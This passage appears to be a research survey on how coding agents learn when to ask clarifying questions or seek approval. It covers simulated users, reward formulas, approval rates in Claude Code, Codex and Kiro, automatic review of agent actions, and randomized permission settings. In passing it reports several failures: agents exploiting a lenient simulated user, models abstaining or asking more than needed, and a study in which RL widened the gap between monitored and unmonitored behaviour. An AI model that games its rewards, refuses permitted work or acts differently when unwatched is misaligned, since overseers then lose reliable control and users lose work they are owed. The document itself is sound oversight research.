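The main objection to all these methods is that the agent learns to deal with a language model playing a person, which is why Cursor trains on real users. The agent may exploit the simulator's habits. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), an agent learned that a cooperative simulated user would reveal the next part of its goal in response to any vague invitation to say more, and soon the agent asked little else. Training with a stricter simulated user fixed this.

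Pranav M R and colleagues checked for the same problem by having another model review 667 of their simulated user's answers to the patient-trained assistant. Of the hidden details in those answers, only 1% were volunteered, while 18% came after the assistant asked for them specifically and 81% after it named a general topic. Almost a third of the answers gave away two or more details, although the simulated user had been instructed to give one at a time. The assistant also succeeded with people, which suggests that its questions work outside the simulation.

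In *SWE-WhatIf*, Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) measured the resemblance more directly. They built simulated users from recorded coding sessions by extracting what each user wanted, what would satisfy them, and what prompted each request. For example, if the original user objected because the agent committed code too early, the simulated user objects only if the new agent also commits too early.

Sixteen users of coding agents supplied their own sessions and reviewed simulated versions of themselves. They marked 49% of the replies "Sounds like me", 38% "Partly" and 13% "Not like me". Some found the replies too formal or wordy, and a few said the simulation kept insisting on a point they would have dropped.

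That is a fairly good result for an unusually careful simulator. Kim and colleagues also tested a simulated user that received a list of the person's goals, which is closer to the usual practice. Its replies scored 26 out of 100 for similarity to the real users' messages, compared with 53 for SWE-WhatIf. It asked for something before the real user had in 78% of its sessions. A user who says everything at the start raises *p* and gives the agent less reason to ask, so training with one could teach the agent to ask too little, even if each reply sounded natural.

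For training, it matters more that a simulated user reacts to the agent's questions like a person than that it sounds like one. The 16 participants judged the replies as a whole, so their ratings don't show how well the simulator imitates someone who is tired of questions or doesn't know the answer. Kim and colleagues also used SWE-WhatIf to test agents, not to train them.

Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, criticize the usual practice of training on fully specified tasks with an automatic check and no human involved. They propose AutoInteract, a training method that learns how people react to agents from recordings of real coding sessions and builds user profiles that differ in traits such as vagueness, pushback and how often the user changes the requirements. Simulated users with these profiles then turn ordinary coding tasks into conversations that reveal the requirements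 gradually.

The researchers compared AutoInteract with RL on the original versions of the same tasks, where the whole request comes at once. The table gives the share of correct solutions on two tests. The first presents programming problems over several turns, and the second recreates real coding sessions with a simulated user.

| Model and test | Untrained | RL on original tasks | AutoInteract |
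| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-4B, problems over several turns | 23.0% | 36.7% | 43.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, problems over several turns | 37.2% | 38.0% | 50.6% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, recreated sessions | 6.0% | 17.0% | 20.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, recreated sessions | 34.9% | 27.1% | 38.5% |

The 27B model's rate of correct solutions fell from 34.9% to 27.1%, which is some of the most direct evidence that RL without a user can make an agent worse at working with one. The result comes from 109 tasks run twice, so chance could account for some of the drop, and the smaller model improved with the same kind of training. The solution rate also doesn't show whether the 27B model asked fewer questions.

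AutoInteract doesn't train the model to decide whether to ask either. The simulated conversation is written before training starts, and the model produces only the final reply, which tests then score. The model learns to use what a user has said over several turns. On the recreated sessions, the 27B model trained this way solved more tasks than the untrained model but needed more correction from the simulated user.

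The conversations mattered more than how realistic the users were. Replacing the learned profiles with one fixed description of a user lowered the 4B model's score on problems over several turns only from 43.2% to 42.7%. Without conversations, the score fell to 29.2%. The profiles helped more with consistency on the recreated sessions. An agent that had to choose its own questions might depend more on how realistically users answer them.

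### Why these rewards seldom cover confirmation

Nearly all of these rewards concern missing information. An agent that knows exactly which records it plans to delete isn't missing any, so none of them gives it a reason to seek approval first.

The rule shows why a pass-or-fail reward is too weak for this. Let *e* be the chance that the planned action is wrong and *H* the amount that a wrong action takes off the score. If the user would catch every mistake, confirmation is worth its cost when:

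*e* × *H* > *c*

With a 2% chance of a mistake and *c* = 0.1, asking for approval raises the expected score only if *H* is greater than 5. When success scores 1 and failure 0, *H* can't exceed 1, so training favours going ahead without asking. To change that, designers would have to raise *H* or reward the request for approval itself.

Recent work has mostly left this unchanged, apart from OpenAI's training for computer use and some of the tasks in Wang and colleagues' retail training. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to practical problems in RL, tells developers to train agents only on copies of real systems, where they can't do lasting damage. For the finished product, it recommends having a human confirm irreversible actions, limiting the agent's access, and recording what the agent does. This is sound advice for protecting live systems during training, but it means the agent doesn't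 encounter the person who approves its actions until training is over.

The newer ways of crediting questions might help an agent keep an existing habit of confirming. InfoPO's method gives credit for a "yes" when the reply changes what the agent does next, as it does if the agent would otherwise have waited. An agent that would have gone ahead anyway gets no credit, so the method offers little help once the agent has lost the habit.

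Simulated users who object to unwanted actions could also teach confirmation, but only with a suitable score. SWE-WhatIf multiplies an agent's success by a factor that falls with each message the user has to send:

score = success × (messages from the real user + 1) ÷ (messages from the simulated user + 1)

An agent that asks "May I commit this?" and one that commits too early get the same score if they finish with the same code. Each receives one message from the simulated user, a reply in the first case and an objection in the second.

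## How often a person decides in Claude Code, Codex and Kiro

To simulate users and permission settings realistically, developers need to know how people supervise agents. Most of the figures come from the companies that sell the products. They show that users approve nearly everything the software asks about, that it asks less and less often, and that Claude, at least, still stops to ask questions of its own.

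### How users answer approval prompts

Claude Code users accept 93% of approval prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026). *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) analysed one week of interactive sessions in the command-line tool of Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. Permission requests were raised by 15.8% of tool calls, and users approved 97.1% of these requests, so they rejected about one tool call in 220. In the same week, 13.4% of sessions started with approvals switched off.

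Many approval prompts are for steps that hardly anyone would refuse. In an example from Giri and Raina, a user who asked Kiro to fix a failing test had to approve running the tests, editing the source file, and running the tests again. A high approval rate could also mean that users have stopped reading the prompts, which Anthropic calls approval fatigue.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans. A plan for the leap-day fix might say that subscriptions will renew on 28 February, which gives the user something to disagree with. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because a plan covers many actions and rejecting a plan may just mean asking for a small change. Still, users who approve nearly every permission prompt evidently do make decisions when the software shows them a real choice.

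### The move to automatic review

Claude Code originally asked before every file write and shell command by default, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. In auto mode, a second model reviews actions. Anthropic made this mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August 2026 and has since extended this to every plan, although organizations that use its configuration for US health-privacy law still start in manual mode. Anthropic staff told Willison that almost everyone at the company uses auto mode.

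*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default, but doesn't define an interruption. If the figure counts Claude's own questions as well as approval prompts, part of the increase could come from Claude asking fewer questions, since auto mode also tells it to keep working without stopping for clarification.

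OpenAI reports a larger change for Codex. According to Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, sessions with Auto-review stop for human approval about 200 times less often than sessions with manual approval. They illustrate this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use:

| What happened | Actions |
| --- | --- |
| Ran inside the sandbox, with no approval needed | 9,280 |
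| Went to Auto-review, which approved them | 713 |
| Auto-review rejected them, and Codex found another way | 4 |
| Auto-review rejected them, and Codex stopped to ask the user | 3 |

With manual approval, each of the 720 actions outside the sandbox would have interrupted the user. The ratio depends on how the user sets up the sandbox, so other companies may see a smaller change. Even with manual approval, a person would have decided on only about 7% of all actions.

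Kiro introduced its own automatic review in November 2026 and leaves it off by default. In a trial by Amazon staff, existing permission rules handled about 70% of actions, and a model reviewed the rest. The model sent the user about 2% of the actions it reviewed, or 0.6% of all actions, not counting any that the user's own rules always send for approval. The users were different from those in the earlier sample, so the comparison with 15.8% is only rough.

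Some people return to closer supervision for sensitive work. Vorwerck interviewed an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro who uses auto mode for all his coding and once left an agent running from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. When Claude reviews a colleague's code, however, he approves actions himself. An engineer at the software company Gusto manually checks each tool call when a session touches live infrastructure. Both are satisfied customers featured in a company's publicity, so they may not be typical, but they show that one person can supervise the same agent much more closely for some tasks than for others.

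### How often Claude stops to ask

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has the best published data on agents' questions in real use. It covers late 2025 and early 2026, before auto mode existed, and its comparison of questions and interruptions uses 500,000 interactive Claude Code sessions. Claude stopped for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Users also interrupted more on harder tasks, but their interruptions rose more slowly than Claude's questions.

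Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons for a sample of these stops. The most common were:

| Why Claude stopped | Share of stops |
| --- | --- |
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval or confirmation before acting | 11% |

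At least one widely used agent therefore still asks questions. But Anthropic trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous, so the data can't show how often Claude would ask without that training. Like OpenAI's results for Operator, the data show that developers can make an agent that asks if they want one.

These figures don't show that Claude asks at the right times. Anthropic cautions that some of the questions may be unnecessary, and that features such as planning mode may affect how often Claude asks. Claude asks more on harder tasks, but this is only partly reassuring because harder tasks probably leave more undecided. If a hard task left five times as many decisions open as an easy one and Claude asked twice as many questions, it would be asking about a smaller share of them.

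The confirmation figure is even harder to interpret. It is a share of Claude's stops, not of its risky actions, so it can't be compared with the recall OpenAI measured for its computer-use agents. Claude Code's software also asked for approval by default at the time, so many requests from Claude itself would have been redundant.

Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among new users to about 9% among experienced ones. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction. Anthropic interprets both increases as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in when needed. That is plausible, though experienced users may simply be attempting harder tasks.

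Among tool calls made through Anthropic's public API, which other companies use to build their own agents, some form of human involvement was less common on complex tasks (67% of calls) than on the simplest ones (87%). Both figures are upper bounds, because the classifier sometimes detected human involvement where there was none.

### Newer figures

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of the decisions about how to do it, in about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. Each user prompt led to about 10 actions on average, and about 16 when Claude made most of the planning decisions.

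So Claude made roughly 30% of the decisions about what to do. The leap-day renewal date could be one of these. The study doesn't separate choices the user was happy to leave to Claude from guesses it made when it should have asked. It also leaves out non-interactive use, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity, so people probably make a smaller share of decisions overall than these figures suggest.

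Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* warns developers that the company's newest public model sometimes ends its turn early on long tasks, either with an offer to continue or at an ordinary obstacle such as a timeout. It also has advice for developers whose agents ask for unnecessary approvals. The guide gives no rates, but OpenAI's guide to GPT-6 Astra includes similar advice on reducing pauses. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that training has steadily made agents pause less, though an agent that pauses needlessly may still fail to ask about the renewal date.

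### What developers want from their agents

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. Of these, 64% said they often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. The share for each kind ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected services.

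Developers who reviewed code closely were not much more careful about approving actions. Among those who closely reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help either. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often did this, compared with 43% of those who didn't know of one. The association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

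Developers were clearer about when they wanted an agent to stop. Before changes to critical or security-sensitive code, 65% wanted it to check with them, and 57% wanted it to pause when instructions were ambiguous. Their reasons for interrupting agents were similar:

| Reason for stepping in | Share of developers |
| --- | --- |
| The agent misunderstood the task or headed the wrong way | 65% |
| It chose a wrong or overcomplicated approach | 54% |
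| It changed more than the developer had asked for | 51% |
| It was about to run a risky or destructive command | 34% |

A clarifying question might prevent many of the misunderstandings at the top of the list. An approval prompt is better suited to the risky commands at the bottom. Approval prompts may already be stopping some of those commands, which would make risky commands a less common reason for people to step in.

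The survey also suggests that developers share no typical level of supervision that a training environment could copy. Respondents rated how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 activities, such as testing and planning. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in their ratings, and differences between activities explained only 2.1%.

These are self-reported habits, and Wu and colleagues kept only 203 of 583 submissions after screening out careless, duplicate and possibly automated ones. They point out that approving a familiar action without much thought can be sensible. In a separate survey of practitioners, *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), eight of 115 participants said they hadn't noticed agents asking for permission.

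### Is the mismatch shrinking?

An agent in auto mode may work for hours without human input, much as it would in a training container. If most use is heading this way, training without a user is becoming more realistic, and it rightly teaches agents to find information for themselves and finish the job. Teaching them to expect frequent approvals would prepare them for a kind of product that is disappearing.

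Some of this resemblance comes from the product's instructions. *Proceed Without Asking*, a blog post by the Claude Code user elliotmilco, quotes a passage from the product's system prompt that tells Claude the user isn't watching and "cannot answer questions mid-task". The passage tells Claude to go ahead with reversible actions that follow from the request, and to stop only for destructive actions or real changes of scope. elliotmilco objects that the first part is false, because they were there and could have answered. An instruction like this can make the model think no one is present when someone is.

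The opposing argument is that fewer prompts leave more to the model's own decision to ask. Suppose an agent is about to do something the user wouldn't want. Let *s* be the chance that the agent asks about it unprompted, and *h* the chance that an approval prompt would otherwise lead the user to catch it. If the two are independent:

chance that the mistake goes through = (1 − *s*) × (1 − *h*)

With invented values of *s* = 0.5 and *h* = 0.3, 35% of such mistakes go through. Without the prompt, *h* is 0 and 50% go through. To bring that back to 35%, the agent would have to ask 65% of the time instead of 50%. If the user is inattentive, *h* is small and removing the prompt lets fewer extra mistakes through, but removing it never reduces the share that go through.

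Automatic review by a second model can make up for the lost approval prompts when the danger is visible in the action, such as a command that deletes the customer table. It is a poor substitute for clarifying questions, because the second model usually lacks the same information as the first. If nobody has said that the company wanted renewals on 1 March, the reviewer can't catch an agent that picks another date.

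Longer tasks also create more occasions to ask. Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* says that the more work Claude does, the more unknowns it may run into, and that it has to settle them with its best guess of what the user wants. Planning ahead doesn't always help, because some unknowns turn up only deep in the work.

The two arguments are partly about different things. Products are becoming more like training in that the agent has less contact with a person, but the consequences of mistakes are not becoming more alike. A wrong renewal date lowers a training agent's reward, while in a product it means charging real customers on the wrong day. Products also have a user who can come back from lunch and answer a question an hour later, which a training container lacks. For interactive sessions, the argument that more now depends on the model seems stronger. In an unattended job where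 nobody will reply, the agent instead needs to know when to stop and report.

### Why approval rates can't settle this

Approval rates are the easiest figures to collect, but they fit either argument. Let *b* be the share of prompts that propose something a careful user would refuse, and *a* the chance that the actual user notices. If users never refuse a good action:

approval rate = 1 − *a* × *b*

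A 97% approval rate could mean that 3% of proposed actions are bad and users refuse all of them. It could also mean that 30% are bad and users refuse only a tenth of those, so 27 bad actions in every hundred go ahead. In both cases, removing the prompts would let through three more bad actions per hundred. The approval rate therefore shows how many actions users stop, but not how many bad ones they approve or how much harm is at stake, since three refusals might involve badly named files or a live database.

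The approval rate also depends on which actions require approval. Suppose users see 1,000 prompts and refuse 30, for an approval rate of 97%. If the product stops prompting for 900 routine actions that users always approved, they see 100 prompts and refuse the same 30. The rate falls to 70%, even though neither the agent nor the users have changed.

Approval rates also leave out clarifying questions, because the prompt for an edit looks the same whether or not the agent asked first.

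A better measure would be how often an agent asked when it needed something from the user. Claude Code's change of default gives Anthropic one chance to measure this. Pro, Max and Team users moved to auto mode before other customers, so Anthropic could compare how often the same model asked in each group, on similar tasks, before and after 14 August. Auto mode changed both the approvals and the instructions about asking, so separating their effects would take another test that changes only one of them. Anthropic's published figures on how often Claude asks all come from before the switch.

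## Varying permission and approval settings between training episodes

Developers supervise the same agent closely on some tasks and hardly at all on others, but a training environment with one fixed level of supervision can match only one of these situations. An alternative is to vary the level between episodes. For example, the user might answer within a minute in one episode, be absent in another, and have to approve every deletion in a third.

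Nobody appears to have published a direct test of varying permission and approval settings between training episodes. OpenAI's training on written confirmation policies comes close, but OpenAI has not released a comparison with a model trained under a single policy. The case for varying the settings therefore rests on reasoning about rewards and on experiments that varied something similar, such as the penalty for asking a question.

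### Drawing a setting for each episode

In this design a setting has five parts. The values below are only examples.

| Part of the setting | Possible values |
| --- | --- |
| Whether a user is present | Present; back later; absent |
| How long a reply takes | A minute; an hour; until morning |
| Which actions need approval | None; deletions and payments; every edit and command |
| How often the user refuses | Only wrong actions; some sound ones too; hardly ever |
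| What the agent knows about the setting | Everything; a few clues; nothing |

Training then repeats these steps:

1. Pick a task. List the actions in it that could do harm, and what each would cost if it were wrong.
2. Draw a value for each part of the setting, leaving out impossible combinations such as an absent user who replies in a minute.
3. Configure the harness and the simulated user to match. The simulated clock can jump forward while the agent waits, so an hour's delay needn't take an hour.
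4. Describe the setting in the agent's instructions, leave clues to it, or do neither.
5. Run a group of attempts, such as eight, at the same task under the same setting.
6. Score each attempt on its result, then subtract the cost of asking and waiting and the harm done by any wrong action.
7. Update the model and draw again.

The fifth step keeps GRPO's comparisons fair. If four of the eight attempts had a user and four didn't, the first four would tend to score higher because the agent could get answers, and training would reinforce whatever else it did in those attempts. Pranav M R and colleagues avoided this by drawing the simulated user's patience once per group.

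Training tries to maximize an average over all the settings:

average reward = sum over settings of (share of episodes with that setting × average score in that setting)

The agent also needs suitable ways to stop. *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026) describes a phone agent with two actions for this. With one, the agent asks for everything missing from the instruction in a single question and resumes when the user answers. With the other, it hands control back to the user at a critical screen, such as one for a payment or a deletion. Because clarifying and confirming are separate actions, designers could score them separately.

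Some developers already vary what an agent can do. In *Salesforce Koa* (2026), the training system withholds a tool partway through a conversation, just as the simulated customer makes a request that requires it. The agent has to explain the limitation or ask for something. This resembles a refused permission, but training covers only that one reply, not what the agent does afterwards.

Some permission rules should be enforced outside the reward. *Personalizing Large Language Model Agents with Small Policy Models* (2026) treats permissions and mandatory confirmation as limits on which actions are possible. A training environment could enforce outright bans the same way, with the harness blocking a banned action however useful it would be. The reward would then only have to cover what the agent does after the action is blocked.

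### Domain randomization

The idea has a precedent in robotics, where models trained in simulation often fail in the real world because the simulation is slightly wrong. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) trained a network to locate objects on a table from a camera image. For each training image, a program chose random colours and patterns for every surface, moved the camera and the lights, and added up to ten other objects as distractions. The researchers did not try to make the images realistic.

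The hypothesis was that, with enough variety in training, the network would treat the real world as one more variation. Although all its training pictures of the table were simulated, the network located objects in 480 webcam images to within about 1.5 cm on average. This was accurate enough for a robot to pick up objects in a cluttered scene.

The technique works here because the varied properties don't affect the right answer. A cube is in the same place under red light and white light, so the network learns to ignore the light. *Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) explicitly divides each scene into relevant and irrelevant properties and randomizes the irrelevant ones.

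An agent should behave differently under different permissions, unlike a robot, which should behave the same under all lighting. If the same behaviour scored best in every setting, more variety would only teach the agent to ignore the settings more reliably.

Other uses of domain randomization are a better model. Tobin and colleagues mention earlier work that varied friction and delays for a robot pivoting a tool in its gripper, a task where the right grip does depend on friction. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) describes policies that have memory and maximize their average value over many simulated environments, the same kind of objective as the one above. A robot with memory can presumably notice a slip and tighten its grip, and an agent could likewise notice that nobody has answered its first question.

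### Hidden and visible settings

Suppose the agent in the leap-day example is about to rewrite the damaged customer records. Its plan is wrong with probability 0.05, and a wrong rewrite does *H* units of harm. Asking does 0.02 units of harm if the user is present and 0.5 if the agent is unattended, because work then stops until somebody returns. If asking always prevents the mistake, it is worthwhile whenever the expected harm from not asking, 0.05 × *H*, exceeds the harm from asking.

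At *H* = 1 the expected harm is 0.05, so the agent should ask only if the user is present. At *H* = 20 the expected harm is 1, so it should ask or stop whether or not the user is present.

If the two cases are equally common and the agent can't tell them apart, the average penalty for asking is (0.02 + 0.5) ÷ 2 = 0.26. At *H* = 1, this is far more than the expected harm, so an agent that maximizes reward never asks, even when a user is present.

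An agent that knows the setting should ask when the user is present and *H* is above 0.4, and stop when the user is absent and *H* is above 10. An agent that doesn't know the setting has a single threshold at 5.2. Between 0.4 and 5.2, it fails to ask present users who could easily have answered, and between 5.2 and 10, it holds up unattended jobs that should have gone ahead. Hiding the setting makes no difference below 0.4 or above 10, so an agent can learn never to wipe a production database without approval even if it doesn't know whether a user is present.

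Hiding the setting from the agent also makes the best behaviour depend on the mix of episodes. At *H* = 1, asking is worthwhile only if a user is present in more than about 94% of episodes. If the agent knows the setting, the mix affects only how much practice it gets in each setting, not which behaviour is best there.

The agent doesn't need to be told whether a user is present if it can use its first question to find out. At *H* = 1, asking that question leads to an average loss of 0.26, compared with 0.05 for going ahead, a difference of 0.21. If the user is there, which happens half the time, asking then reduces the average loss by 0.03 on each later decision. Using the first question as a test is therefore worthwhile only if more than 14 similar decisions remain, as they might in a long migration but not in a small bug fix.

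Products can give the agent this information much more easily. In *GenericAgent* (2026), the software notifies the agent when the user has been away for more than 30 minutes. A fixed policy then prohibits payments, publishing and destructive changes to the system.

If the reward leaves out the harm, *H* is effectively zero, and the agent maximizes its reward by never asking, even when it is told clearly in its instructions that a user is waiting to help.

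### Training on a stated price

Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, ran the closest thing to a test of varied, visible settings. They trained Gemma 2 9B, an open model, on questions such as how many national basketball championships Louisville has, which could mean the men's team or the women's. The model could answer directly, give answers for several readings, or first ask one clarifying question. For each conversation, a program drew a price per question and a price per word, and stated both in the prompt:

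reward = accuracy − (price per question × questions asked) − (price per word × words in the answer)

Accuracy was scored from 0 to 100, so penalties of 0, 2 and 20 per question correspond to 0, 0.02 and 0.2 on the scale of the example above. The table gives the share of conversations in which each model asked a question.

| Model | Price 0 | Price 2 | Price 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained | 55% | 43% | 18% |
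| Gemini 3 Flash, prompted | 34% | 30% | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 24% | 34% | 50% |

The trained model asked less often as the penalty for asking rose. At penalties it hadn't met in training, it asked at rates between those for the neighbouring penalties. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which only had the penalties explained to it, asked more often as the penalty rose. Gemini 3 Flash asked less often, but didn't reduce its asking enough.

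The model's individual decisions were less accurate than the averages suggest. When raising the penalty for asking from 0 to 20 should have changed whether the model asked, it changed correctly 45% of the time. On a second set of questions, about financial documents, it did so 62% of the time. It also asked for clarification on 26% of the basketball-style questions that had only one reading, compared with 40% of the ambiguous ones.

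Before choosing which behaviour to train on, Berant and colleagues averaged the reward over all the plausible readings of a question, so that a lucky guess didn't look like a good decision. The same averaging would be useful for coding. In the leap-day task, a designer could write hidden tests for both renewal dates and grade each guess against both. Any guess would then score 0.5, while asking first could score close to 1.

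Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, tried a similar idea and got the opposite result. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems and told it how confident it had to be before answering. They drew this threshold, *t*, at random between 0 and 1 for each problem. A correct answer scored 1, "I don't know" scored 0, and a wrong answer scored −*t* ÷ (1 − *t*). How often the model refused hardly changed with *t*. It refused too often even at *t* = 0, where a wrong answer had no penalty.

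Wu and colleagues attribute the failure to the noise that random thresholds add to training. The size of the penalty may also have contributed, since it rises from 1 at *t* = 0.5 to 99 at *t* = 0.99. The experiments were preliminary, and the results shown cover only 60 training steps. Still, a model can evidently fail to learn how its reward depends on a setting, even when it can see that setting.

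Their alternative was to have the model state its confidence and to apply the threshold afterwards, which worked much better. An agent could similarly report a 5% chance that the rewrite is wrong. The harness would then determine whether to ask, based on that estimate and whether the user is available. This would avoid having to train the agent under every permission setting, but the agent would still have to recognise when it was making a risky choice, and its estimates would have to be roughly right.

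*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate the effects of different parts of the training setup by training Qwen3-14B on trivia questions in four versions. Two versions showed the model the same varying thresholds. In one, the penalty for a wrong answer followed the stated threshold, and in the other it stayed fixed. Comparing them should show whether the model learns from the reward that the stated threshold matters. The comparisons were inconclusive, perhaps because each run used only 504 questions.

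Adding a separate model trained to decide which answers to release raised the share of questions answered from 20.2% to 30.9% and lowered the error rate among those answers from 23.0% to 14.5%. On a second set of questions, though, never answering would have scored better than using this model.

Sometimes an agent has to infer the setting from context. Ranaldi and Pucci (2026), in *Learning Multilingual Agentic Policy to Control Sycophancy*, trained models to deal with users who state false beliefs, with an adjustable cost for asking questions and another for agreeing with the user. With the second cost low, Llama-3-8B opened with a clarifying question 72% of the time when questions were cheap and 14% when they were expensive. (With both costs at zero it did so only 6% of the time, which is hard to explain.)

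A second component then learned to predict suitable costs from the conversation, using the costs that had produced the highest reward as training examples. That may be reasonable for conversational style, but it would be a bad way to infer permissions. An agent that assumed the highest-scoring setting would tend to conclude that it could do anything, regardless of what the user had allowed.

### A coding agent with twelve kinds of user

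In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) varied the simulated user, which is closer to varying supervision. Their agent receives a vague bug report and has to find the functions that need changing. Training rotated through 12 users with different preferences, including one who wants no questions, one who can answer only at the beginning, one who wants at least three questions, and one who wants the agent to try first and ask only when stuck.

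The score adds up the task result, a small bonus or penalty for the effort the questions require, and a small bonus for following the user's preference or penalty for not following it. Asking the user who wants no questions anything subtracts 1, the same amount that perfect success adds. The table compares the starting model, Seed-OSS-36B, with versions trained on the task result alone and on the full score. All figures are out of 100.

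| Training | Found the right functions | Low effort for the user | Followed the preference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 38.6 | 43.7 | 69.1 |
| Task result only | 56.8 | 42.5 | 57.4 |
| Full score | 56.3 | 75.6 | 89.3 |

The agent trained only on the task result was about as good at finding functions as the one trained on the full score, but it was worse than the starting model at respecting the user's preferences. This is some of the best evidence that training with varied users isn't enough to teach an agent to respect their preferences unless the score depends on how it treats them.

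The study doesn't show whether the agent would follow a new rule about when to ask. Sun and colleagues held back eight preferences for testing, and training improved performance on those too. But all eight concern the form of a question, such as writing it in Italian, avoiding commas or including a joke.

The preference score counts only sessions in which the agent asked something, so it excludes those in which the user wanted no questions and the agent rightly asked none. After training, the agent asked at least one question in every function-finding test with a vague request. If those tests included users who wanted no questions, the agent ignored their preference.

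The published formula also limits each attempt's score to between 0 and 1 before comparing it with the group, so an attempt that destroyed the customer table, with a harm of 20, would count no worse than one that just failed. Anyone adapting this method to teach confirmation would have to remove the limit.

### Approvers who always say yes

If a simulated approver agrees to everything, asking can't prevent a mistake. Let *a* be the chance that the approver catches a wrong action. Asking is then worthwhile when:

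0.05 × *a* × *H* > cost of asking

At *H* = 1 with the user present, training will teach the agent to skip confirmation if *a* is below 0.4, because of how the simulated user behaves. Simulated users are almost always cooperative, as Bao and colleagues point out, so *a* could easily be below 0.4 for a language model playing a helpful customer.

Copying real approval rates wouldn't solve this. Users approve well over 90% of permission prompts, and a simulator that approved at random at that rate would catch almost no bad actions. Refusing at random is little better, although it gives the agent practice at stopping.

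A better approach is to give the approver information the agent lacks. In the leap-day task, the approver could have a list of the records the bug actually damaged and object if the agent's plan touches any others. The designer would then know which plans were wrong and could set *a* directly.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) warns that real approvers can grow careless when the agent needs them only for approval. A faithful simulation of such users would teach the agent that asking them is pointless. Designers may reasonably prefer a simulated approver who is more attentive than most people, since they want the agent to give its user the chance to object.

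### Agents that ask too much

Rewarding questions carelessly produces the opposite problem, an agent that asks too many. When Sun and colleagues trained without bonuses or penalties for questions, the agent asked 4.65 questions per task, and only about half were good. With penalties, it asked 0.81 and 90% were good. With both penalties and the small bonus, it asked 1.10 and 93% were good.

Thirty-three people with programming experience then worked with the agents. Participants thought the trained agent asked roughly the right number of questions in 79% of cases, although some complained that its questions were excessive or generic.

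A heavy penalty for harm can also stall training. If an agent is wrong 30% of the time, as it might be early on, its expected harm at *H* = 20 is 6, so stopping is much better than acting. Once all eight attempts in a group stop at the same point, they score the same and GRPO gives no learning signal. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) notes that several research groups have encountered such an "abstention trap".

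Varying the settings might help here, because episodes with harmless actions and no approvals would keep the agent practising the work itself. Designers could also start with a small *H* and raise it as the agent improves. Both remedies are plausible, but there is little evidence for either.

### Mixtures that don't help

The best-supported objection is that training on a mixture of conditions often fails. Bao and colleagues trained with a mixture of masking rates and found no gain beyond noise. Pranav M R and colleagues trained an assistant with users of varying patience, but it didn't get better with impatient ones. Mixing in 10% unanswerable mathematics problems restored abstention in most models but lowered their accuracy on some answerable problems.

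In the first two of these, the agent wasn't told at the start which condition it was in, so they are better evidence about hidden settings than visible ones. This is only a partial answer, because the model that Wu and colleagues trained knew its threshold and ignored it. Whether a visible mixture works probably depends on details such as the number of settings, the range of penalties and the length of training.

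Performance may also drop when the user's request is already clear. On 100 coding tasks with the original, precise descriptions, the success rate of Sun and colleagues' agent fell from 55.8% to about 53%. With so few tasks, that could be chance.

Varying the settings could multiply the amount of training. Sun and colleagues repeated every training task 13 times, once for each kind of user and once with a precise request. If the settings had five parts with three values each, there would be 243 combinations. A training run wouldn't need to cover them all, because an agent that learns what each part means should be able to combine them. But the agent would get little practice with rare combinations, so designers might include the dangerous ones more often than they occur in use.

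Making supervision visible carries its own risk. In *Training Natural Schemers*, Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) found that RL on monitored episodes alone widened the gap between monitored and unmonitored behaviour in a model they had first given certain traits. The design here should therefore include unattended episodes and penalise harm in them as heavily as in attended ones, so that a user's absence changes only how much reward the agent loses by asking.

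### Whether prompts and harness rules are enough

Writing an instruction is much cheaper than training a model, and in OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, a written policy more than halved unintended outcomes. Berant and colleagues' results suggest otherwise, but the two Gemini models they prompted are well behind current ones, and the newer of the two did better. A current model might need only a sentence about who is present and what needs approval.

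Harness rules are even more dependable for actions that a program can recognize. If the software won't send a payment without approval, nobody needs to train the agent to ask first. These rules help much less when the agent guesses a detail such as a renewal date, because a program can't easily recognize a guess.

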